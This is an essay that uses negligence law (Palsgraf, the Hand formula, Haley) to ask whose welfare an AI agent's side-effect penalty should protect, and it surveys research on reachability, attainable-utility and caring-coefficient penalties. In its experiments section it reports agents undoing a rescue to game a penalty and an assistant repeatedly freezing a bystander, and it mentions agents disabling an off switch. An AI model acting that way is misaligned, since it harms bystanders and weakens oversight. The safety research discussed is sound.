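# The Duty of Care in Negligence Law as a Guide to Whom an AI Agent's Side-Effect Penalty Should Protect

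## What negligence law and side-effect penalties each decide

Negligence is the branch of the common law under which people have to pay for damage they cause through carelessness. A careless person has to pay only if he or she owed the victim a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm that person or people of that class. One way to make an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking its own actions) safer is to add a side-effect penalty to its objective. This term lowers the agent's score for harmful changes its task did not call for. Its designers have to decide whom the penalty protects, much as the law decides to whom a duty of care is owed.

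Suppose an agent controls the power and gates on a building site at night, and its operator scores it partly on cost. After the last delivery, it can save money by switching off the floodlights, but there is an open trench near the fence. A worker who has stayed late could fall in and break a leg in the dark, and so could a child taking a short cut home or a thief who has come to steal copper cable. Whose injury should the agent weigh against the saving on electricity? The worker is the easy case. The child has no right to be there but is still a child, and reasonable people disagree about the thief.

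### The five elements and who decides them

Suppose a human manager had switched off the lights and the worker fell. To win damages in an American court, the worker must prove what *Abusing “Duty”* (Esper and Keating, 2006) gives as the textbook elements of negligence: duty, breach, actual cause, proximate cause and injury. Duty means that the manager owed the worker reasonable care, and breach means that switching off the lights fell short of it. Actual (or factual) cause means that the worker would not have fallen had the lights been on. Proximate cause means that the harm was closely enough connected to the carelessness. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* frames this as whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same general type. A fall in the dark easily meets that test, but a lightning strike on a worker whom the dark had delayed does not.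 Injury means that the worker was harmed, so the worker could not win damages for a near miss.

Many lawyers count four elements because they treat causation as one. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found the four-part list in nearly every state. Combining causation changes only the count, but they also pointed out a substantive difference in the drafts of the Restatement then circulating, whose basic negligence provision had only three parts and omitted duty. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's systematic statement of US common law, which influences courts without binding them. The version the Institute adopted in 2010 does have a section on duty, but the episode shows that lawyers disagree about how important the concept is.

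The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and the jury usually decides the other elements of negligence. Esper and Keating note that duty is the only element whose existence is a matter of law. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before a jury hears it. The Michigan Supreme Court acknowledged exceptions in both directions in *Kandil-Elsayed v F & E Oil, Inc* (2023). A jury can resolve a disputed fact on which duty depends, and a judge can rule on breach when the evidence leaves nothing to dispute.

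That Michigan decision illustrates how much the division matters. Ahlam Kandil-Elsayed slipped on a snowy path at a gas station. Renee Pinsky, whose appeal the court heard at the same session, tripped over a thin cable that an employee had strung across a supermarket checkout lane. Since 2001 Michigan judges had treated the obviousness of a danger as part of duty, with narrow exceptions, and the state's Court of Appeals had ruled against both women on that basis without a trial. In 2023 five of the seven justices moved obviousness from duty to breach. On the same facts, each business now owed its customer a duty of care, and a jury could consider whether it had taken enough care and whether the customer's own inattention should reduce the damages. Justice Viviano, dissenting, thought the majority had left duty with no real meaning.

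In Texas, the worry has been that judges decide too much under duty. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023) describes a 2017 case in which a visitor to an apartment complex was assaulted and robbed. The trial judge heard two days of evidence, with experts on each side, and then ruled that the owner had owed the visitor no duty. Texas judges make such rulings by weighing the risk, foreseeability and likelihood of injury against the usefulness of the conduct and the burden of guarding against harm. Justice Willett agreed with the outcome on appeal but observed that a jury would weigh much the same factors in deciding whether the owner had been careless, so the judge was in effect doing the jury's job. The Restatement (Third) addresses this problem by removing foreseeability from duty and leaving it to the jury under breach. Iowa and Nebraska have adopted this approach, while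 Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have rejected it.

Duty settles who counts and breach settles how much care they get, though the two are less neatly separated in real litigation. This is still the right way for a penalty's designer to read the law, because a ruling on duty typically covers a class of people, such as customers on a shop's premises, while breach depends on the details of the particular case. The designer is in roughly the position of a judge ruling on duty when choosing the protected parties (everyone whose losses the penalty counts), since that choice comes before deployment. The agent has to estimate during deployment how dark the site is and whether anyone is likely to be near the trench.

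### How much care

Negligence law has a famous formula for how much care a person must take, which comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tier of barges broke loose from a pier in New York. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, who should have been looking after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before, and nobody noticed the leak.

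Was it careless of the owner to leave her unattended? Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and concluded that no general rule could cover them, because the answer varied with three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking when

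B < P × L.

Hand offered the algebra tentatively, saying that "possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief". He accepted that a barge must not be the bargee's prison, but held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, imagines Sam, who is building on his house and could put up extra scaffolding to stop material falling on his neighbour Susan's shed. To add invented numbers, suppose the scaffolding costs $300 and that without it there is a 5% chance of $8,000 in damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × $8,000 = $400, which is more than the scaffolding costs, so Sam is careless if he skips it. If the scaffolding cost $500, skipping it would not be careless.

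If three other neighbours also had sheds within range, each at the same risk, the total expected loss would be $1,600. On the usual reading of the formula, Sam would then have to put up even the $500 scaffolding. The formula determines how much care Sam owes once someone has decided to whom he owes it, but B, P and L don't determine whether the three extra sheds belong in the sum. If a judge had ruled that Sam owed their owners no care, their $1,200 would presumably drop out, leaving $400, and he could skip the scaffolding.

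Hand caused some of the confusion on this point by calling the result the owner's "duty". In present-day terms it is a test of breach, and Weil states it that way in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Hand assumed that a drifting barge is a danger to nearby vessels and that its owner had to consider them.

Atiq's objection to adding up burdens and losses across people should make a designer wary of copying the formula straight into an agent. In the 1970s Ford argued that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto car would cost $137 million across all vehicles and avert only $49.5 million of harm. By that calculation the feature was not worth adding, but the jury still found Ford negligent. Atiq explains the verdict by arguing that one should first compare the person who would bear the largest burden with the person who faces the largest expected loss, and only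 then look at totals. Eleven dollars looks very small next to one person's risk of dying in an explosion. A designer whose penalty simply totals the welfare of everyone affected is adopting the approach Atiq objects to, perhaps without realising it.

In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger (2025) gave 1,046 people short negligence cases with B, P and L spelled out in plain language. Participants judged defendants more harshly when B was less than PL. They also judged defendants more harshly as the risk increased, especially its probability, regardless of whether B was less than PL. This second effect persisted even when Jaeger told participants exactly what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. I would not rely on its size, because the participants read vignettes and were not sworn jurors who had sat through a trial.

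### What a side-effect penalty is for

Agents need a side-effect penalty because designers commonly give them a numerical reward and let them learn whatever actions raise the total. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard statement of the resulting problem, crediting an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". Its example is a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over if that is the quicker route.

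The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of the world gives no weight to the others, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. If the score of the agent on the building site includes only deliveries and costs, the agent will put saving a few pence of electricity ahead of protecting the worker's leg, even without any ill will towards the worker.

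Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest penalising side effects in general, so that the agent prefers to do its job in ways that disturb little else. Disturbance is hard to define. An agent that loses points whenever the room departs from its original state has a reason to stop other people from changing the room too. A better penalty compares the results of the agent's action with a baseline, for instance what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

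Even a well-chosen baseline does not settle which of the three people at the trench the penalty should protect. Amodei and colleagues treat change as a stand-in for harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Ideally, they want an agent that understands all the other agents around it, including humans, and avoids harming their interests. Taken literally, that would protect the worker, the child and the thief equally. Equal protection may be right, but it is a substantive moral position, and the paper offers no argument for or against it.

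### Who pays, and whose welfare counts

Most legal writing about AI and negligence is about who must pay when an AI system injures someone. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that American law already applies to AI developers, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In one of its examples, a user tells a model to make money, the model hacks into bank accounts, and the developer may be liable for failing to guard against that. A court deciding such a case has no reason to ask what the model's objective should have contained.

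In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers an agent that wrongly moves a cardiac patient down a hospital's surgery list, and another that turns on a stove while the resident sleeps. The developer in such a case will say that nobody could have predicted the particular error. Abungu replies that developers choose to build opaque systems and should not escape liability because of unpredictability they created, so courts should treat physical injury by autonomous agents as foreseeable in broad categories. This is a serious argument about who should bear the loss, but it is no reason to change the weight the agent puts on the sleeping resident's burns, which should have been high from the start.

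The two questions can call for opposite answers. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair, and that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a designer copied those limits into a penalty, the agent would stop counting victims after the first few thousand. Conversely, a developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing in negligence if the child still falls into the trench, but the agent should have taken the child's safety into account anyway.

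Rulings on liability are therefore evidence for the designer about whose welfare to count, but their value depends on the judges' reasons. Michigan's justices moved obvious dangers from duty to breach largely because the state had changed how it divides damages between a careless defendant and a careless plaintiff. An agent does not divide damages, so that reason is of little use in designing its penalty. But the Michigan Supreme Court also explains that a business owes its customers more protection than it owes other people on its land because it invited them in and implicitly assured them that it had made the place safe. That reason concerns the relationship between the person who creates a danger and the person who meets it, and it could apply equally to an agent that controls the lights.

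## How a penalty can weigh the welfare of others

The first general side-effect penalties measured how much an action changed what the agent itself could do afterwards, so other people's welfare affected the score only indirectly.

### Penalties on the agent's own abilities

In the simplest form, the agent receives its task reward minus β × d at every step. Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that movement matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built d from the places the agent can still get to. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks as the journey gets longer, and is 0 if the agent can never arrive. Then

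d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state and the sum runs over all |S| possible states y. This is the average loss of reachability. An agent that pushes a box into a corner can never get it out again, so it pays more than an agent that pushes the box sideways.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave their agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and charged it for changing its ability to earn them:

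penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward of kind i the agent could expect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer divides the penalty by a scale factor and multiplies it by a weight λ before subtracting it from the task reward. Because of the absolute value, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes better able to earn these rewards, which gives it less reason to disable its own off switch.

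The future-tasks method starts from the reason side effects matter to a designer, who may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. A robot that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore paid the agent a bonus of

β × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s),

in full when its current task ends and at a reduced rate before that. F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. Vᵢ is a value function, meaning that Vᵢ(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect on that task if it starts from state s.

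### Three baselines

The baseline determines which changes the penalty counts. The obvious choice is the **initial state**, the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld, a small map on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and eating it is irreversible. Agents with this baseline and either a relative-reachability or an attainable-utility penalty took the sushi off the belt.

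**Inaction from the start** compares the actual world with a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since it was switched on. The person eats the sushi there too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash at the far end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so rescuing it counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

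**Inaction at each step** compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped it. The penalty applies once per action, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this baseline handles delayed harm poorly. In the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A penalty that accounts for future effects can penalise the agent for opening the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes it, because the broken vase becomes the default outcome once the door is open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend inaction from the start, although their earlier experiments had favoured inaction at each step.

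Any inaction baseline also depends on what counts as doing nothing. In Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The same problem arises with the floodlights. If they stay on until the agent switches them off, the darkness counts as the agent's effect. If they run on a timer that the agent has to renew every evening, doing nothing leaves the site dark, and the agent incurs no penalty for the worker's fall. Negligence law makes a similar choice when it distinguishes acts from omissions. The 2020 paper takes the default policy as given and leaves how to choose it to later work.

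### Protection by accident

In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, a person paces back and forth across the agent's route, and a collision removes the person from the map. An ordinary agent walked straight into the person, while an agent with the attainable-utility penalty completed its task without a collision. The second agent's extra reward functions were random, and it had not been programmed to value people. As few as five of these functions were enough to prevent side effects.

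The result is encouraging, but the agent spared the person for the same reason that it spared a crate in another test. Losing either one changed the rewards it could later collect. Suppose a world has four states, in which a worker's leg is either sound or permanently injured and a lamp is either working or permanently broken. The agent can reach all four at the start, but only two after it injures the leg or breaks the lamp. Relative reachability, ignoring travel time, therefore gives the same penalty of 0.5 for either harm. Krakovna and colleagues did suggest weighting states by how much people value them, but those weights would have to come from something other than the agent's own abilities.

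*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in which the accidental protection that a future-task penalty gives other people can fail. An agent cooks in a shared kitchen before somebody else comes in to cook. The paper compares its own method with one modelled on future tasks, in which the agent imagines doing the next person's task itself. When both cooks had the same abilities, the agent behaved identically under the two methods, taking one extra step to close the fridge.

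The two agents acted differently when the next cook had a peanut allergy. The future-tasks agent wiped the kitchen down, which took one step and would have been enough for the agent itself, but the next cook could not use the kitchen. The agent that considered the other cook's own value function took two steps and disinfected it. In another test, a tall agent put the salt on the top shelf, where it could easily reach it, and the shorter cook needed an extra step to get it. The researchers designed these tiny kitchens to expose this fault, but the fault comes from the formula and would remain in a bigger kitchen.

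### Adding other people's value functions

The remedy is to put the other parties' value functions into the agent's reward. In the fullest statement of the method, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, assume that the agent works alone until it reaches a final state, after which other parties act according to fixed habits. The agent does not know exactly what they want. It has a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The entries can stand for different people, or for different guesses about one person. Before the final step, the agent's reward is α₁ × r₁, where r₁ is the ordinary task reward. At the final step it is

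α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′),

where s′ is the final state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the agent cares only about its task, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its task reward altogether.

This reward encourages the agent to help people as well as to avoid harming them. For a designer who wants only a side-effect penalty, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with

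min(V(s′), V(s₀)),

where s₀ is the initial state. The agent loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than at the start, but gains nothing for leaving someone better off.

Suppose the site agent stacks a delivery in a way that helps the crane driver and hinders the electrician, who are equally likely to arrive next. The driver's value rises from −10 to −4, and the electrician's falls from −10 to −14. Under the ordinary formula, the average rises from −10 to −9, so the agent gains. The losses-only formula leaves out the driver's improvement and counts the driver at −10, so the average falls to −12 and the agent loses.

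But if the designer had entered the two workers as a single value function, their combined value would have risen from −20 to −18 and the penalty would have registered no harm. Whether one person's gain can cancel another's loss therefore depends on whether the designer gives them separate value functions. Alamdari and colleagues concede that even with separate value functions, the agent may harm someone and then do just enough good to make up for it. Their losses-only formula also uses the initial state as its baseline, so it counts a loss for a party whose prospects would have worsened anyway.

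To treat people differently, the designer gives each party i its own coefficient. The final-step reward becomes

α₁ × r₁ + γ × Σᵢ αᵢ × Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ(s′),

where Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess about what party i values. This is the formula a designer would need in order to count the worker, the child and the thief at different rates. It also shows how the future-tasks method relates to this one. Set every coefficient except the agent's own to zero, ignore discounting, and the formula turns into the basic future-tasks reward with β = 1. Everyone else in the world has a weight of nothing.

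The worst-off version replaces the sum over parties with a minimum, so that only the party with the lowest weighted value counts:

α₁ × r₁ + γ × minᵢ (αᵢ × Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ(s′)).

Alamdari and colleagues take the idea from the maximin rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which judges a society by how its worst-off member fares. In this version, when values are negative, as they are in the gridworld tests, a higher coefficient lowers a party's weighted value, so the agent attends more to that party. When values are positive, a higher coefficient has the opposite effect. If the worker and the thief each have a value of 10 and coefficients of 2 and 0.5, their weighted values are 20 and 5, and the agent attends only to the thief. A designer who uses this version should first check whether the values are positive or negative.

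A test with a doll shows that the versions can lead to very different behaviour. Six agents take turns to play with the doll, and the one being trained decides where to leave it. With the ordinary formula, the agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it considers only the least favourable of the possible value functions, it leaves the doll where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest. With the losses-only formula, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would make things worse for one agent. The future-tasks agent leaves the doll at its own door.

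### What the coefficients did

The clearest numerical results come from a gridworld loosely modelled on Minecraft. Two agents must each make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and access to a factory that has only one key. In the version where both work at the same time, the second agent follows a fixed routine, and the first receives its own reward plus α₂ times the second's at each step. Every step deducts a point, and the second agent loses 100 points if it can't finish.

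| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so it is worthwhile once 90 × α₂ exceeds 1, or α₂ exceeds 1/90 (about 0.011). Letting the other go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the threshold is exactly 1. In terms of Hand's formula, the agent takes a precaution when B < α × P × L. The coefficient scales the victim's expected loss up or down before the agent compares it with the burden.

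The exact coefficient hardly matters when the burden of taking care is much smaller than the expected loss. Any value between 0.011 and 1 produces the same behaviour and avoids nearly all of the harm. If an hour of floodlighting costs pence and a broken leg costs thousands of pounds, even a low coefficient for the thief would keep the lights on, provided someone is reasonably likely to be near the trench. The coefficient starts to matter when the burden and the expected loss are of similar size.

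α₂ can also be too high. In a version where the agents take turns, as α₂ increased from 0 to 7, the first agent began by returning the key and ended by carrying extra wood to the factory for its successor, which lost the first agent 12 points. The second agent gained less than the first lost, so their average reward fell.

In the garden example, each party has its own coefficient. Three agents want to walk from the same starting point to the same exit, and they lose a point for each step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. Agent 1, the one being trained, gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If it gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden, and if it gives agent 2 a coefficient of 1, it walks round. If the coefficient is 10, agent 1 gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces agent 3 to walk round as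 well.

On these numbers, building the fence is the right choice for this agent, assuming that agent 3 would otherwise cross the garden once and that the fence does not lengthen agent 2's own walk. Let n be the number of extra steps in the detour. Agent 1 chose the detour when agent 2's coefficient was 1, so n is at most 20. With a coefficient of 10, saving the garden from agent 3 is worth 10 × 20 = 200. The agent weighs this against 50 for the fence plus n for agent 3's extra steps, a total of at most 70. Building the fence is the better choice at any coefficient above (50 + n)/20, a threshold between 2.5 and 3.5.

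Together, the three agents give up at least 50 points to save 20, and agent 3 bears part of that loss because someone else has a high coefficient. A designer who gives one class of people extra protection should expect other people to lose something as a result.

### Choosing the coefficients

Alamdari and colleagues offer no method for choosing the coefficients. They acknowledge that different parties may gain rewards on very different scales, and that nobody has a settled way to compare them. In the garden example, a coefficient of 10 applied to a loss of 20 produces the same behaviour as a coefficient of 1 applied to a loss of 200. A rule that sets coefficients by legal status, such as a lower one for trespassers, therefore has no definite meaning unless the designer has first put everyone's losses on a common scale.

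The value functions are a problem too, since a wrong guess about what people want can lead the agent to harm them. One shortcut is to have the agent imagine itself in the other party's place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a robot this way in a room it shared with a cat. As they lowered the weight on the robot's own interests, it harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive. The shortcut works when the same thing would harm both parties, but a robot without allergies would not learn that peanuts could harm the next cook by imagining itself in the cook's place.

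Applying the penalty only at the end also creates a perverse incentive, because an agent that expects a large deduction at its final step may try never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if every step reduces its total reward and there is no discounting, but a designer would have to ensure that both conditions hold.

### Later work on other people's options and power

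In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) applied the same formulas to pluralistic alignment, the aim of fitting an AI system to the differing values of many people. They suggested giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns, or letting a group vote on a shared value function. Both ideas give the designer a procedure for making what was previously a free choice. The paper has no new experiments, so how well these ideas work remains unknown.

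A different approach protects what people are able to do, so it doesn't require knowing what they want. The 2022 paper included an early version, in which the agent earns reward for leaving a mail-room key where others can use it. With a coefficient of 1, the agent left the key where two of five people could reach it; with 5, where four could; and with 25, where all five could.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an assistant reduces a bystander's power while helping its user. The measure, empowerment, is the amount of information a person's actions carry about the state of the world a few steps later. It is low when the same thing happens whatever the person does. In 400 randomly generated gridworlds, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on its objective and abilities. The 96%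 came from an assistant that inferred its user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place, which it did repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

In some layouts the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box. This counts as a loss of power because Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by luck. If they had compared it with an assistant that does nothing, leaving the box in place would presumably have counted as harmless.

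Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, the bystander gained power in 52% and saw no significant change in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues used equal weights as a starting point and do not defend them as correct, since they say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

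Researchers have since applied side-effect penalties to agents built on large language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) concerns agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, an explicit penalty for harming the absent team cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, with the share of favours they granted falling from 77.5% to 70.5%. The reduction in harm justifies that loss, but the researchers had already decided that the absent team was a protected party.

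*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting λ, the overall weight on the penalty, while the agent runs. The method comes with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It would spare a designer from guessing λ, but someone must still decide which outcomes are undesirable and for whom.

People also have an interest in holding accurate beliefs. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended an existing penalty so that in certain cases the agent also avoids harmful effects on what others know or believe. For example, a worker who wrongly believes someone has covered the trench is in danger even if the agent has moved nothing.

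### People who are not the user in model behaviour documents

The companies behind the leading language models publish, in prose, how they intend their models to treat third parties. One aim of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent serious harm "to users or others". OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other values include harm minimisation.

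OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasons that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be making moral judgments at a very broad level. Anyone who sets caring coefficients for the general public makes similar judgments in numerical form.

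In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes the parties Claude acts for from everyone else, but still asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of the others. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

These documents are written guidance and contain no numerical penalty. A model trained on them may well trade a user's convenience against a stranger's injury at some consistent rate, but that rate can't be read from the text the way 1/90 can be read from the craft-world rewards. An outsider would have to estimate it from the model's behavior.

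## Foreseeable plaintiffs

Someone has to decide which parties the caring coefficients apply to. In negligence, a person owes care to a foreseeable plaintiff, meaning anyone a reasonable person in the same position would have seen to be at risk, individually or as a member of a class. The case that made this idea famous, Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co., began with a parcel of fireworks at a Brooklyn railway station.

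### The parcel on the rails

In August 1924 Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform with a ticket to Rockaway Beach when another train began to leave. Two men ran for it. The second, carrying a small parcel wrapped in newspaper, jumped aboard and seemed about to fall. A guard in the car reached out to help him in, and another pushed him from behind. The parcel, which contained fireworks, fell onto the rails and exploded. The shock knocked over scales further along the platform, and they hit Palsgraf.

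She sued the railway, and a jury awarded her $6,000. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, overturned the award in 1928 by four votes to three. Thirteen judges heard the case, including those in the lower courts, and Prosser (1953) pointed out in *Palsgraf Revisited* that seven of them thought it was at least a matter for the jury.

### Cardozo's argument

Chief Judge Cardozo wrote the majority opinion in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). He doubted that the guards had wronged the man with the parcel, but he argued that Palsgraf would lose even if they had.

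Cardozo began by treating negligence as a relation between people, in which a person is always careless towards someone. Palsgraf therefore had to show that the guards had wronged her, not just that they had behaved badly in general.

According to Cardozo, an act is careless towards the people it foreseeably puts at risk: "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". Driving at reckless speed through a crowded street wrongs the other travellers because anyone can see that the driver might hit them, but the same driving would not be wrongful on a race course.

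Nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested that it could hurt someone well down the platform. Cardozo added that even if the guard had thrown it down on purpose, he would not have appeared to threaten Palsgraf's safety, so he could hardly be more liable for doing the same thing by accident.

That left the possibility that the guards had wronged the passenger by endangering his parcel, and that Palsgraf could sue based on that wrong. Cardozo refused to let her sue as "the vicarious beneficiary of a breach of duty to another". Although the passenger's interest was in his property and hers was in her bodily safety, Cardozo thought she would have lost even if the two interests had been of the same kind. Since he found no wrong to her, he did not need to discuss causation.

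Cardozo accepted that a careless person can be liable without foreseeing exactly how an accident will happen, and that someone who fires a gun must consider anyone within range. He also accepted that a jury should sometimes decide who was within the range of danger. Palsgraf's lawyer asked for a rehearing, complaining that the opinion had placed Palsgraf too far away. The court replied that she would have lost even if she had been closer, because nobody knew that the parcel contained explosives, so the guards' ignorance seems to have mattered more than the distance.

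### Andrews's reply

Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty of care, which exists to protect society, "not to protect A, B or C alone". Someone who speeds down Broadway is negligent whether he hits an approaching car or misses it by an inch, and he wrongs everyone who might have been there. In his view, once an act unreasonably threatens somebody, anyone it injures could sue, even a person outside the apparent danger zone.

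Andrews supported this with claims that courts already allowed. Children could recover for the negligent killing of their father, and an insurer could recover from the person who carelessly started a fire. These examples are weaker than they look because the defendant in each had committed an ordinary wrong against someone else, whose loss led to the claimant's, while Palsgraf was suing over her own injury.

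If people owe care to everyone, something else has to limit liability. Andrews relied on proximate cause, and he was frank that drawing the line was "practical politics" and not logic. His example was New York's rule on fires. If a railway negligently set fire to a haystack, and sparks from it set fire to the haystack owner's house and the neighbour's, the owner could recover from the railway but the neighbour could not. In drawing the line, Andrews would consider whether the act was a substantial factor in the harm, how directly it led to the harm, how distant the harm was in time and space, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen it.

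Andrews also used foresight, but he took the explosion as given and asked what would naturally follow. In his example, a chauffeur carelessly hits a car that, unknown to him, is full of dynamite. The explosion kills a nearby pedestrian, and glass cuts a man sitting in a window a block away. Nobody would predict the man's injury from a collision alone, but anyone might predict it from an explosion. On this approach, injury to a woman standing 25 or 30 feet from the fireworks was very likely.

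The disagreement decided who paid for Palsgraf's injuries, but it would hardly have changed what the guards should have done. Suppose the chance that a parcel wrapped in newspaper would explode and hurt a particular bystander was one in ten million. At $6,000 per injury, Palsgraf's expected loss was $0.0006, and the total for a hundred people on the platform was six cents. A sensible guard would still have kept the man from falling off the moving train, because the harm from a fall was much greater than that expected loss.

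Like the guards, an agent choosing an action has only its forecasts. It cannot look back from an explosion that has already happened, as Andrews did, but it can adopt his view that the duty of care is owed to everyone and multiply each person's loss by its probability.

### The rescuer, the blind man and the woman behind the tram

Cardozo had already interpreted foreseeability broadly in *Wagner v. International Railway* (1921). A railway car went round a curve with its doors open and threw out a passenger near a bridge. His cousin, Arthur Wagner, walked back along the trestle in the dark to look for him and fell. The trial judge told the jury that Wagner could recover only if the conductor had invited him onto the bridge and followed him with a light. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. Cardozo wrote that "danger invites rescue" and held that a wrong to the person in danger is also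 a wrong to the rescuer, even if the wrongdoer did not foresee a rescuer.

Cardozo treated rescuers as foreseeable because people predictably go to each other's help, and the railway could not escape liability by showing that this particular rescue was a surprise. A designer should likewise make the penalty protect rescuers. If an agent's forecast stops when the worker falls into the trench, it misses the colleague who climbs in afterwards. If switching off the lights creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall, and one fall in ten also injures a rescuer, it creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone who is nowhere near the site when the lights go off.

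The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a case similar to the building site example in *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965). Workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across the path as a guard. A sighted person would have noticed it. John Haley, who was blind, was walking carefully with a white stick, but the stick missed the hammer and he tripped over it, losing his hearing in the fall. The lower courts had ruled against him, but the Lords held that the board owed a duty of care to blind pedestrians too, because about one Londoner in 500 was blind and it was common enough to see blind people walking alone.

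If one person in 500 was blind, and blind people were as likely as anyone else to be out walking, the chance that at least one of 500 people passing the trench in a day was blind would be about 63%. A light fence of the kind the Post Office already used would have protected blind pedestrians. An agent that models the average pedestrian, who can see, would make the same mistake as the workmen.

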